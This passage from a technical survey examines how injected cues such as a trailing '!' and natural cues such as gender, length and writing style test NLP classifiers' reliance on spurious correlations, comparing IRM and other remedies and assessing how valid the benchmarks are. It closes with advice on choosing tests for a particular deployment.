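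BERT classifies about 93% of clean SST-2 sentences correctly, so their wording is on average better evidence of the label than a cue that matches it 90% of the time. A large drop in accuracy with a cue of that strength therefore suggests that the model relies too much on the cue. The same drop on AG News with 20% label noise may not suggest this, because the noise is added to make the wording weaker evidence.

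### A reversed cue is harsher than a useless one

In a conflicting set, the cue always points to a wrong label. In practice, the correlation may instead disappear, for instance when a website changes its house style. The cue is then right as often as chance, and a model that relies on it loses less accuracy than on the conflicting set.

If the cue is right in a share q of the test texts, expected accuracy lies on a straight line between the two extremes:

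```
accuracy = q × aligned accuracy + (1 − q) × conflicting accuracy
```

For the worked example with q = 50%, this gives 83.25%. Compared with clean text, the model loses 6.75 points if the marks stop predicting the label and 19 points if they always point to the wrong label. It matches its accuracy on clean text when the marks point to the right label 78% of the time, and exceeds it when they do so more often.

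The formula works well on the SNLI results of Dranker and colleagues. After standard training, BERT was tested with a token that indicated the right label 80% of the time and with one that was always wrong. A straight line through those two accuracies predicts 85.1% for a random token, which is right a third of the time. The measured accuracy was 85.2%. Compared with the model trained without the token, BERT lost about 4 points with the random token and about 10 with the one that was always wrong. More than half of the reported drop in accuracy therefore depended on the assumption that the cue would reverse.

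Reversal can also exaggerate how well a remedy works. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested methods for generalising to new settings and found that they clearly beat standard training only when the artificial correlation was extreme. In those cases, standard training relied entirely on the correlation and did worse than chance after the reversal, which left plenty of room for improvement. Even then, these methods did much worse than standard training on data without the added correlation.

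Fully reversing the cue is still a sensible way to detect reliance on it, since reversal magnifies a small effect. But researchers should also report accuracy when the cue matches the correct label only as often as chance, and state which of the two conditions the model is likely to encounter.

### Edited text may be unusual in itself

A model may change its answer because an edit made the text strange, regardless of what the mark indicated in training. The random-mark control measures this effect, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the model learned two separate rules, one for texts with an odd token and one for all other texts.

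Bastings and colleagues planted nonsense tokens that their models followed almost perfectly, yet average accuracy on the original test texts fell by at most 0.6 points. A model can therefore fail every example in which the token conflicts with the text and still classify ordinary reviews about as well as before. This failure matters only if the model will be used on texts that contain the token.

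An edit can also change the correct label. Adding "!" to a lukewarm sentence might lead some readers to rate it as more positive, and a model that changed its prediction in the same way would be right. Experimenters can easily check for this by having people label a sample of sentences with and without the mark and counting how many labels change. The check matters more for sentiment than for news topics.

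### A remedy may receive the answer in its environments

In the AG News comparison from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, the two training environments differed systematically only in how reliable the colour word was. This split gave IRM a strong hint about which feature to reject, while standard training used the same texts without the split.

The result supports the claim that IRM can use such a division, but it is no evidence that anyone could produce one for an unknown cue. Real sources of text, such as two review sites, differ in vocabulary, length, subject and raters as well as any one suspicious feature. A useful extra control is to assign texts to environments at random and train again. The cue's strength would then be nearly equal in both, so IRM should lose its advantage. If it still beats standard training, the gain must come from something else, perhaps the penalty making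 the model less confident.

The choice of training environments can matter more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) examined this on coloured digits, where the usual test reverses the relation between colour and label. Adding a training environment with the same relation left every baseline method much worse in the reversed test than elsewhere, while adding one with the opposite relation brought the worst result much closer to the others. In the second case, the training data already contains the kind of example that the test is supposed to introduce.

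Choosing settings can leak information in the same way. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The paper compared nine methods on seven datasets under three such rules, and carefully implemented standard training matched the state of the art on every dataset. Some published improvements may therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline or settings chosen with knowledge of the test.

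### Passing with one mark says little about others

A model whose accuracy does not measurably drop when a final "!" conflicts with the label might still follow a colour word or a name. Prevalence and strength describe how well a cue predicts the label, but Hermann and colleagues show that a model's use of a feature also depends on its availability, or how easily the model can extract it. They made features more available by enlarging them, repeating them or encoding them more simply. In one image experiment, a network favoured the colour of a large circle over the colour of a small square, even though the square's colour predicted the label better.

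Cues in text can also differ in availability. A final "!" appears once, while the AG News procedure put a colour word before every "the", "of" and "to". Both cues could have the same prevalence and strength, but the colour words are much more available. Hermann and colleagues did not test language models, so the size of the effect in text is an open question.

Even cues that look interchangeable can behave differently. Dranker and colleagues used three invented tokens, one for each label, and inserted them all in the same way. When they added the same token to every test example, the "neutral" token lowered accuracy under standard training more than the other two did. With only one token, the estimate would have depended on which one they chose. A claim of robustness should therefore be based on several cues that vary in form, position and number of copies, and should cover only cues of those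 kinds.

### Is every predictive word spurious?

All of these tests assume that the experimenter can tell a spurious feature from a legitimate one. This is easy with an injected mark, but few features of natural language are as clear-cut. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the extreme position that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which predicts a positive review but also occurs in sarcastic and negated sentences. They call a task a competency problem if no single word carries any information about the label, so a model has to combine words to get the answer.

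They say it makes sense to exploit the word "amazing" if the goal is an accurate sentiment classifier. If the goal is to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, they consider the word a distraction that the experimenter should control for. The same model could therefore pass by one standard and fail by the other.

Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as rejection. People start with balanced examples, but whenever a chosen word appears with the less expected label, they discard the example with probability r. The word's strength then becomes:

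```
strength = 1 / (2 − r)
```

A strength of 90% corresponds to discarding 89% of the contrary examples. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the bias stays the same and becomes easier to detect. Their statistical test shows why. For a word that occurs n times and has an observed strength of p in a balanced two-label dataset, they calculate:

```
z = (p − 0.5) / (0.5 / square root of n)
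```

A word with a strength of 55% has a z of 1 after 100 occurrences, which is compatible with chance, and a z of 10 after 10,000. When Gardner and colleagues applied the three-label version to SNLI, many ordinary words deviated from chance, including "for", "to" and "there".

These weak correlations also affected models. Given a single word as its entire input, a model trained on SNLI assigned a label an average probability 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. For another model, on a much smaller dataset, the difference was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the figures may not describe how the models treat the same words in a sentence.

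Their theory also applies to test sets made by rewriting texts. Under strong assumptions, edits remove word correlations only if they change the label about half the time. Edits to a set of yes-or-no questions came close, with a median of 43%, and most of the correlations disappeared. Edits to IMDB reviews changed the label every time, and the correlations were as common as before.

### Informativeness and invariance

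Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this definition mixes two properties. A feature is informative if it predicts the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature in a text would not change the correct label. Eisenstein uses artificial restaurant reviews, such as "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious", to show that neither property determines the other.

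Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. If a number α sets the strength of that tendency, the four combinations have these probabilities:

```
pizza and positive, sushi and negative:   (1 + α) / 4 each
pizza and negative, sushi and positive:   (1 − α) / 4 each
```

The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α) / 2. At α = 0.8, 90% are positive, which is the strength used for many injected cues. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict the label, even though replacing it with "sushi" in a finished sentence doesn't change the sentence's sentiment or its label.

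A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose half of the positive reviews contain "is delicious" and half contain "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews contain "is disappointing" and half contain "isn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label alone, but changing either one reverses the meaning.

| Feature | Predicts the label alone? | Does changing it change the correct label? |
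|---|---|---|
| Injected "!!" | Yes | No |
| "Pizza", if reviewers prefer it | Yes | No |
| "Delicious", in ordinary reviews | Yes | Often |
| "Isn't", if negation is perfectly balanced | No | Yes |

The delicate balance in the last row would hardly ever occur in real text, so almost every word will predict some label slightly. Counting correlations therefore cannot identify the harmful ones. Eisenstein concludes that identifying them takes knowledge of the task, such as knowing that an actor's name should not affect the sentiment of a review. The injected mark is an easy case because the experimenter already knows that it should not affect the label.

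### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi and colleagues turn the distinction into two probabilities:

```
necessity   = chance that the label changes when the feature is replaced,
              among texts that have both the feature and the label
sufficiency = chance that adding the feature produces the label,
              among texts that have neither
```

An irrelevant feature such as "!!" or a director's name is low in both necessity and sufficiency, whereas a negation word can be necessary without being sufficient. In one example, a sentence states that a differential adds up to a large sum over time, and another states that it "will not grow". Without the "not", the contradiction disappears, so the word is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence seldom creates a contradiction.

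The researchers estimated necessity by replacing features with alternatives suggested by a language model and labelling the new sentences themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences and 0 for "!!". With only 20 examples, finding no label changes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between 0 and 0.7.

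*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) separates invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, where a minimal edit changes the true label and the prediction should change with it. An ordinary injected-cue test measures only invariance, because it changes a feature, keeps the rest of the text and counts every changed prediction as a failure. This works for an added "!!" but not for an added "not", which can change the true label. A model that ignores small edits could pass every punctuation test and still miss an added "not".

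Joshi and colleagues found that remedies also work differently on the two kinds of feature. One remedy is to balance the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. They did this with sentence pairs from MNLI, then trained RoBERTa only on pairs with the feature or only on pairs without it, and tested it on both. For "!!", accuracy was similar on the two groups. For word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs call for different skills. Matching "the whole week" with "the entire week" takes knowledge of synonyms, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world.

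Another remedy deletes the feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly finding a direction from which a simple classifier can detect the feature and removing it. Deleting "!!" barely affected task accuracy. Deleting word overlap caused a large drop on the pairs that contradict the overlap rule, because the model needed to combine overlap with other information. The result for "!!", an injected mark, is therefore poor evidence that negation can be deleted safely.

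Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could extract each feature after training. Higher numbers mean easier extraction.

| Training method | "!!" | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.6 | 3.5 |
| Balancing by subsampling | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| Group DRO | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 |

The last two methods reduce the influence of training examples that a cue-only model can already solve. Subsampling and Group DRO made "!!" much harder to extract, but no method did so for word overlap. Results for "!!" varied more than the paper's summary suggests, since debiased focal loss made it slightly easier to extract. The classifier still detected "!!" with at least 97.7% accuracy after every method. Finding a cue in a model's representation therefore doesn't show that the model relies on it.

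Testing whether a model relies too much on a necessary feature is harder, because the experimenter has to keep the feature and change the words around it, and the new words introduce difficulties of their own. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. One set came from HANS, the source of the doctor and lawyer example, and the other came from MNLI's validation data.

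| Model | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa | 56.2% | 93.6% |

Both sets supposedly test the same shortcut, but HANS also requires a model to handle passive sentences and words like "probably" in constructions that are rare in MNLI. Some errors on HANS may come from those constructions rather than from word overlap. Adding "!" to the end of a sentence avoids this problem because the rest of the sentence stays the same, but this works only if the mark doesn't affect the sentence's meaning.

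## Whether the results hold for cues that occur naturally in text

Writers rarely end all their positive sentences with the same stray mark, so a test that uses such a cue may reveal little about how models handle ordinary text. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* argues that appended letters, punctuation marks and words are unrealistically obvious, easy to detect and unlikely to affect sophisticated language models. It gives writing style as an example of a realistic cue. If professional critics write formally and give lower ratings than other reviewers, a model may learn to treat formal language as a sign of a negative review.

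### Subtler cues

The paper compares seven kinds of cue. Three are the word "honestly", its synonyms, and the sentences described earlier that name a country or city. The places named in the test texts never appear in training, so a model can't succeed by memorising names. For the two style cues, a language model (Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters) rewrote whole texts. One cue is whether the language is formal or casual, and the other is whether it imitates Shakespeare or Hemingway.

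The table gives BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews with five ratings and on GoEmotions, a dataset from which the researchers used four emotions.

| Cue | Yelp, cue as in training | Yelp, cue reversed | GoEmotions, cue as in training | GoEmotions, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Synonyms of "honestly" | 63.5% | 44.8% | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| Country or city | 65.0% | 38.1% | 91.5% | 33.7% |
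| Formal or casual | 60.8% | 41.5% | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% | 73.7% | 18.7% |

The last two cues are concepts. They were tested on beer reviews, where the model had to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). For the first cue, the researchers added a passage about aroma to reviews of well-rated beers and a passage about appearance to reviews of poorly rated ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.4% when they reversed this pattern. For the second, every review included an aroma passage with the same rating as the palate, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5% when the two ratings no longer matched.

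The five cues in the table follow the same probabilities, so each is equally informative about the label. Differences between the rows therefore come from how easily BERT picks up the cue and how the editing changed the text. The obvious cue, "honestly", hurt BERT at least as much as most of the subtle ones. With it, BERT dropped 27 points on Yelp, about the same as with the country and author cues, and 71 points on GoEmotions, the largest drop of all. At least for BERT, subtler cues do not seem to reveal a danger that a one-word test would miss.

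The benchmark's setting for cue strength multiplies the probability of adding "honestly" by the same factor for every rating. If the ratings are equally common, this changes how often the word appears but not the share of reviews containing it that have five stars, which stays at 40%. At the full setting, every five-star review contains "honestly", so a review without it can't have five stars, but at 0.8 it can. The researchers measured the word's contribution to a five-star prediction with SHAP, which divides a model's output among the words of a text, and found that it fell from 1.58 to 0.53.

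### Larger models and robust training

The paper also tests three fine-tuned Llama models and three methods designed to resist shortcuts. A2R and CR base their predictions on selected parts of a text. AFR fine-tunes BERT and then retrains its last layer with more weight on examples from poorly represented groups. The table shows how far each model's macro F1 fell when the cue was reversed. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. The first five rows give the average drop over Yelp and GoEmotions, in points.

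| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 40 | 18 | 34 | 16 | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| Synonyms | 27 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 33 |
| Country or city | 38 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 26 | 31 |
| Formal or casual | 35 | 19 | 23 | 28 | 30 | 14 | 35 |
| Author | 39 | 18 | 24 | 23 | 34 | 22 | 37 |
| Aroma or appearance | 13 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 19 | 6 | 15 |
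| Matching aroma rating | 21 | 3 | 9 | 23 | 17 | 21 | 22 |

The cue "honestly" lowered the scores of all three Llama models, so these results don't support the claim that an obvious word is unlikely to affect a large model. The largest drop in the comparison was 56 points, for Llama 2 13B on Yelp with this cue. That drop was not statistically significant, which suggests that the runs varied a lot, but two of the three drops on GoEmotions were significant.

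The Llama models' smaller average drops are also hard to interpret. On GoEmotions and the beer reviews, every Llama model scored below BERT even when the cue was as helpful as in training. They may have relied less on the cues partly because they had learned less from the training data.

Later work on obvious cues found similar effects. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that a single date could steer a model fine-tuned with LoRA, and that grammar checkers and paraphrasing did not reliably remove such tokens from the data. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), prompts unrelated to the task changed the behaviour of models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers searched for prompts that had this effect, so the result shows that large models can respond to irrelevant text, but it does not show that an arbitrary "!" would influence them.

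The criticism is stronger when the purpose of a test is to compare methods. A2R is the most robust model in the table when the cue is the word "honestly", but on the author cue it does worse than every model except BERT and AFR. A2R selects whole sentences, so it can discard the one that names a country, whereas a Shakespearean style runs through all of them. A test that inserted only a single word would not have revealed this weakness.

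But these cues are still artificial, since people seldom write beer reviews in the style of Shakespeare. Unlike appending a mark, rewriting a text can also change its content. BERT reached only 73.7% on GoEmotions with the author cue even when the cue was helpful, compared with about 90% with the other cues, so the rewriting probably obscured some of the emotions. The paper acknowledges that rewriting may also have changed the correct label of some middling reviews.

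### Gender in biographies

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* applied invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to injected words, the actor names described earlier and a natural cue, in each case with a linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT. The natural cue was gender in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled by profession. The classifier did not receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from names, pronouns and other expressions.

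Each task paired a profession in which most biographies were of men with one in which most were of women. The researchers selected biographies so that the person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other, and none of the test set. They also changed 25% of the training labels at random.

Across ten pairs of professions, standard training averaged 43.4% and IRM averaged 78.8%, about 35 points higher. The table shows the most similar pair and the most different pair in the model's representation, along with the averages for the five similar pairs and the five different pairs.

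| Professions | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney or paralegal | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Average of five similar pairs | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Rapper or nurse | 52.7% | 87.0% |
| Average of five different pairs | 58.4% | 85.3% |

As in the label-noise experiments, the cue mattered more when the content predicted the label less well. Attorneys and paralegals do similar work, so gender is relatively useful for telling them apart. Even with IRM, the classifier scored slightly below random guessing on that pair. In a single run with six professions from different fields, a classifier with standard training scored 70.6% on the reversed test, and only about a quarter of its answers followed gender.

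Still, this cue is only partly natural. People wrote the biographies, but the researchers set the strength of the correlation by choosing which ones to keep. They also didn't edit the test biographies, so they couldn't compare predictions for the same biography with and without the cue. Male and female paralegals may describe different kinds of work, which could explain some of the low accuracy.

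### Why the gains on actor names look so small

The same study reports much smaller gains for actor names in film reviews. IRM's best accuracy was 74.5%, only 0.6 points above standard training. The tests differed in several ways besides whether the cue already had meaning for a pretrained model, so these results don't show that IRM fails on such cues.

| | Injected words chosen by label | Gender in biographies | Actor names |
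|---|---|---|---|
| Training texts with the cue | Nearly all | Nearly all | 5% |
| Agreement with the label in the two environments | 70% and 90% | 80% and 99% | 85% and 100% |
| Label noise | 20% | 25% | None reported |
| Penalty weight | 100 | 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| Test texts | Cue always wrong | Cue always wrong | Clean, aligned and conflicting texts combined |
| Gain from IRM | 38 to 58 points | 35 points on average | 0.6 points at best |

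Much of the contrast comes from the test set, which combines three versions of each review and so hides reliance on the names. With a penalty weight of 100, accuracy on conflicting reviews rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, and this gain is the figure to compare with the other two columns. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 72.6% on aligned reviews and from 75.9% to 71.6% on clean reviews, so the combined figure went down.

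The results also depend on how common the cue is. When the researchers put actor names in 25% of the training reviews instead of 5%, IRM's best gain in combined accuracy rose to 1.1 points.

The penalty weight controls a trade-off between accuracy and reliance on the names. The table gives ACAC, the average drop in accuracy from a misleading name, and the gap for each class in points.

| Training | Combined accuracy | Gap, negative reviews | Gap, positive reviews | ACAC |
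|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, weight 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, weight 25 | 74.0% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| IRM, weight 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, weight 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, weight 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

The last row has the lowest ACAC only because its two gaps partly cancel. Ignoring the signs, the average gap rises from about 6 points at a weight of 75 to 10 points at 100. The heavier penalty therefore lowered accuracy without making the model less sensitive to the names. The paper suggests that DistilBERT may associate the two actors with sentiment to different degrees, in which case one penalty weight can't work for both.

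### Length and colour words on AG News

The study's AG News results allow a closer comparison between an injected cue (colour words) and a property that texts already have (length). In the main results, models with standard training scored 41.7% on the reversed test with colour words and 75.6% with length, which suggests that the injected cue was far more harmful.

An appendix gives both results at several levels of label noise, and there most of the difference disappears.

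| Label noise | Colour words, standard training | Length, standard training | Colour words, IRM | Length, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 75.4% | 73.3% | 83.1% |
| 10% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 78.2% | 81.5% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 42.2% | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| 25% | 30.9% | 36.6% | 80.5% | 77.9% |

The main result for colour words corresponds to the row with 20% label noise, while the main result for length corresponds to the row without noise. At 20% noise, standard training does about equally badly with either cue, and IRM gains 39 points with colour words and 38 with length. Without noise, IRM does worse than standard training when the cue is colour words but better when it is length. So on this dataset, the amount of label noise mattered more than whether the cue was a planted word or a natural property of the articles.

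This evidence comes from only one pair of cues and one frozen model. Length may also be unusually easy for this classifier to detect, because the classifier averages the representations of all the tokens in an article. The paper cites evidence that such averages contain information about length.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) also tests both natural and injected cues. The natural cue is gender in the attorney and paralegal biographies. The injected cue is a sentence added after a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, saying that the writer thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect or is unsure. This is more plausible than a nonsense token, since people do express such opinions when they ask for feedback. But the two cues belong to different tasks, so a difference between the results could come from the change of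 task as easily as from the injection.

A cleaner comparison would keep the task fixed. An experimenter could take the biographies, remove as many signs of gender as possible, and insert a neutral token with the same prevalence and strength as gender. Training the same model on both versions, with the same label noise, would show how well the token stands in for gender.

### Searching SST-2 for cues it already contains

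*UNMASK* studies natural cues directly by searching for them automatically. It first checks whether a pattern predicts a label in the data, then whether the trained model uses that pattern.

In the first stage, GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. After removing faulty and duplicate programs, the procedure runs the rest on 5,000 texts. It keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the sample and again in a held-out part. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5, meaning the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. The procedure then selects ten of these patterns.

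The second stage starts with texts in which the pattern points to the wrong label. If the model predicts that label no more often than usual, the pattern goes no further. Otherwise, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but should preserve the correct label. The program confirms the removal, and a second language model judges whether the label still fits. The measure of reliance is:

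```
change = average of P(associated label | edited text)
                  − P(associated label | original text)
```

A pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points and the fall is statistically significant. A person checked 100 accepted edits from two other datasets and found that 94 had kept the correct label. Running the search and generating the edits cost less than $10 for one dataset.

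On SST-2, all ten patterns were sentiment words or phrases. One was a list including "best", "terrific" and "perfect", and 86% of the sentences that matched it were positive. Another contained phrases such as "not enough" and "too much", and every match was negative. Only five patterns were common enough for the second stage, and BERT used none of them by this standard. The average change was about a quarter of a point. On the longer IMDB reviews, the researchers could test eight of the ten patterns and again found none in use.

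The result shows that BERT does not need one particular list of words when another expression of the same sentiment is available. BERT may still rely on the word "terrific", because an edit that preserves the sentiment might replace it with "wonderful", and a model that depends entirely on such words would give the same answer. This behavior is desirable in a sentiment classifier, and the paper reports that it was expected because sentiment words are what the task measures.

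The search could also have missed real shortcuts. A name that occurred in 0.3% of the texts would appear about 15 times in a sample of 5,000 and only four or five times in the 30% held out for confirmation. Even if every occurrence had the same label, that would be weak evidence. Yet actor names this rare changed many of GPT-2's answers. The method also can't find cues that are hard to express as a short program, such as topic or style. The SST-2 result is best read as a failure to find common, simple shortcuts in one training run of one model.

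### Natural cues in other datasets

The same procedure showed that on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing high word overlap between the two sentences lowered BERT's probability for "follows from" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered its probability for "contradicts" by about 8 points. RoBERTa did not measurably respond to three contradiction patterns that BERT used in every run. Natural cues, like injected ones, can therefore affect one model but not another trained on the same data.

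The pattern with the highest odds ratio on MNLI, 10.0, matched pairs with a word like "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second. It failed the test on both models. *UNMASK* treats this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. That is true in general, but this is a poor example because the test had only 27 edited pairs, and the average fall in probability was 7.4 points, about as large as for some patterns that passed.

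On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both models used all ten patterns. Six of the patterns included words for religious, racial or sexual identities, and removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 percentage points. These figures are probably too high for any single cue, because the edits removed all the verified patterns in a comment at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, BERT still used nine of the ten.

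One of the ten was a list of insults such as "idiot", which most people would regard as legitimate evidence of toxicity. The procedure can show that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the model should use it. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) had human annotators check the shortcut words that its search found. Hiding those words from the model helped it generalise to harder examples and other datasets. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) likewise aims to summarise the shortcuts in a dataset and leaves the user to judge which are undesirable.

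Recent studies of fake-news detection describe natural cues that, unlike a single "!", belong to a whole text but can predict a label just as well. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that classifiers in three languages used length as a shortcut for detecting fake news and sarcasm. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audited a widely used fake-news dataset by training classifiers on metadata alone, without the articles. If such a classifier does well, the dataset needs scrutiny, regardless of which model is later trained on it.

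### Whether different tests rank remedies in the same order

An artificial test could still be useful for choosing a remedy if the method that does best on it also does best on natural cues. The evidence so far is discouraging, because the ranking of methods can change even between tests that use only natural cues. In *UNMASK*, a method that reduces the influence of examples a cue-only model can solve did best on HANS, which tests misleading word overlap, and raised BERT's accuracy there by 12.6 points. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups, did not help on HANS. On CivilComments, however, it raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while the first method reached only 64.7%.

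Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined this problem across 22 methods in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They began with published results on two image benchmarks. Waterbirds tests whether a model recognises birds or relies on the background, and NICO++ shows objects in varied settings. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

They then proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training must do worse on some groups than on others, or there is no problem to solve. The benchmark must also give different methods different scores. Finally, it should rank methods much like similar benchmarks do and less like dissimilar ones do, a property called convergent validity.

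To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues measured how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

```
K = log( likelihood of the worst group's labels under a reweighted model
         / likelihood of the same labels under standard training )
```

The reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the cue. A high K means it does much better on the worst group than a model trained normally, so the correlation is a major source of difficulty. Unlike the information measures for prevalence and strength, K also reflects how easily a particular model can learn the cue and the task.

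Nine of the eleven benchmarks in the comparison consist of images. The table gives the scores for the two text datasets and for two image benchmarks with artificial cues. The second and third columns of scores are standard deviations, in percentage points, across groups and across methods respectively. The last column shows how strongly agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows, and higher is better.

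| Benchmark | K | Variation between groups | Variation between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| CivilComments (text) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits (images) | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds (images) | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |

MNLI meets the first two requirements but not the third. Its groups depend on negation, which is often necessary for judging a contradiction, so a method that suppresses irrelevant cues may not help much. This could be one reason its rankings agree poorly with the others. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticizing this use of MNLI, which its creators did not intend.

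However, the verdicts on both text datasets are uncertain. K depends on the model, and the researchers used BERT for text and an image network for images. They state that K can't be compared between the two, but assessing a text dataset's convergent validity seems to require that comparison, since almost all the other benchmarks consist of images.

The coloured digits are the cue in this comparison most similar to an injected text cue. They produce the largest differences between groups and nearly the largest between methods, but their convergent validity is only moderate. An injected "!" would probably meet the first two requirements as easily, since an experimenter can strengthen it until standard training fails. Showing that it meets the third, convergent validity, would take more work, because it would require running the same methods on several injected and several natural text cues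 and comparing the rankings.

Bell and colleagues also suggest how to choose a remedy for a new dataset. The user calculates K for the dataset, finds the valid benchmark with the nearest K and adopts the method that did best there. In five of eight trials on image datasets, this matched or beat choosing the method with the best average performance over valid benchmarks. Most of the gains were small, and in one trial the chosen method scored 7.7 points lower than the one with the best average. They could not test the procedure on CivilComments because they had no suitable text benchmark to compare it with.

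### Choosing a test for a particular use

Until comparable text benchmarks exist, it is best to test a classifier on the changes it is likely to encounter. People who plan to use it can usually name some of the differences between the training texts and future ones, and each difference needs its own test.

| Expected difference | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| A tag, template or piece of markup disappears | Delete it from real texts |
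| The same kinds of names appear with different labels | Swap names within real texts, using several pairs |
| The link between gender and the label weakens | Compare accuracy by gender within each label |
| Texts become longer or shorter | Compare labels using texts of similar length |
| Texts come from new publishers or writers | Leave whole sources out of training and test on them |
| Nobody knows what will change | Search for cues, then test on another dataset with the same labels |

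An injected mark is most realistic for the cues in the first row. Mateos Salles and colleagues point out that leftover markup, templates and metadata can become associated with a label by accident, and AG News contains both markup and agency tags. A single inserted token is a poor substitute for a length or style cue.

A random split of one dataset can't reveal these problems, because the shortcut works equally well in both parts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* therefore recommends reporting three results: accuracy on held-out texts from the same dataset, accuracy on at least one other dataset without further training, and a check that controls for length. Leaving out whole sources serves a similar purpose. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* cites earlier work in which the ranking of fake-news classifiers depended heavily on such choices.

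The test should also match the expected use in the factors that had large effects above: the share of texts with the cue, how well the cue predicts the label, how reliable the training labels are, and the model and fine-tuning method. For example, adding 20% label noise to a carefully labelled dataset creates a different situation from the one the classifier will face.

Suppose a newsroom trains a classifier on AG News to sort its own stories, which have no agency tags. The main test should therefore delete "(Reuters)" and similar tags from the test articles and measure the change in accuracy for each topic. Swapping the tags between topics would show how much the model relies on them, but it would exaggerate the expected loss. The newsroom should also label a few hundred of its own stories, because they will differ from AG News in unanticipated ways. If it wants to use a trailing "!" as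 a quick way to compare many models, it can first run a few of them on both the "!" test and the tag test. The "!" test is a reasonable substitute only if those models rank in roughly the same order on both.
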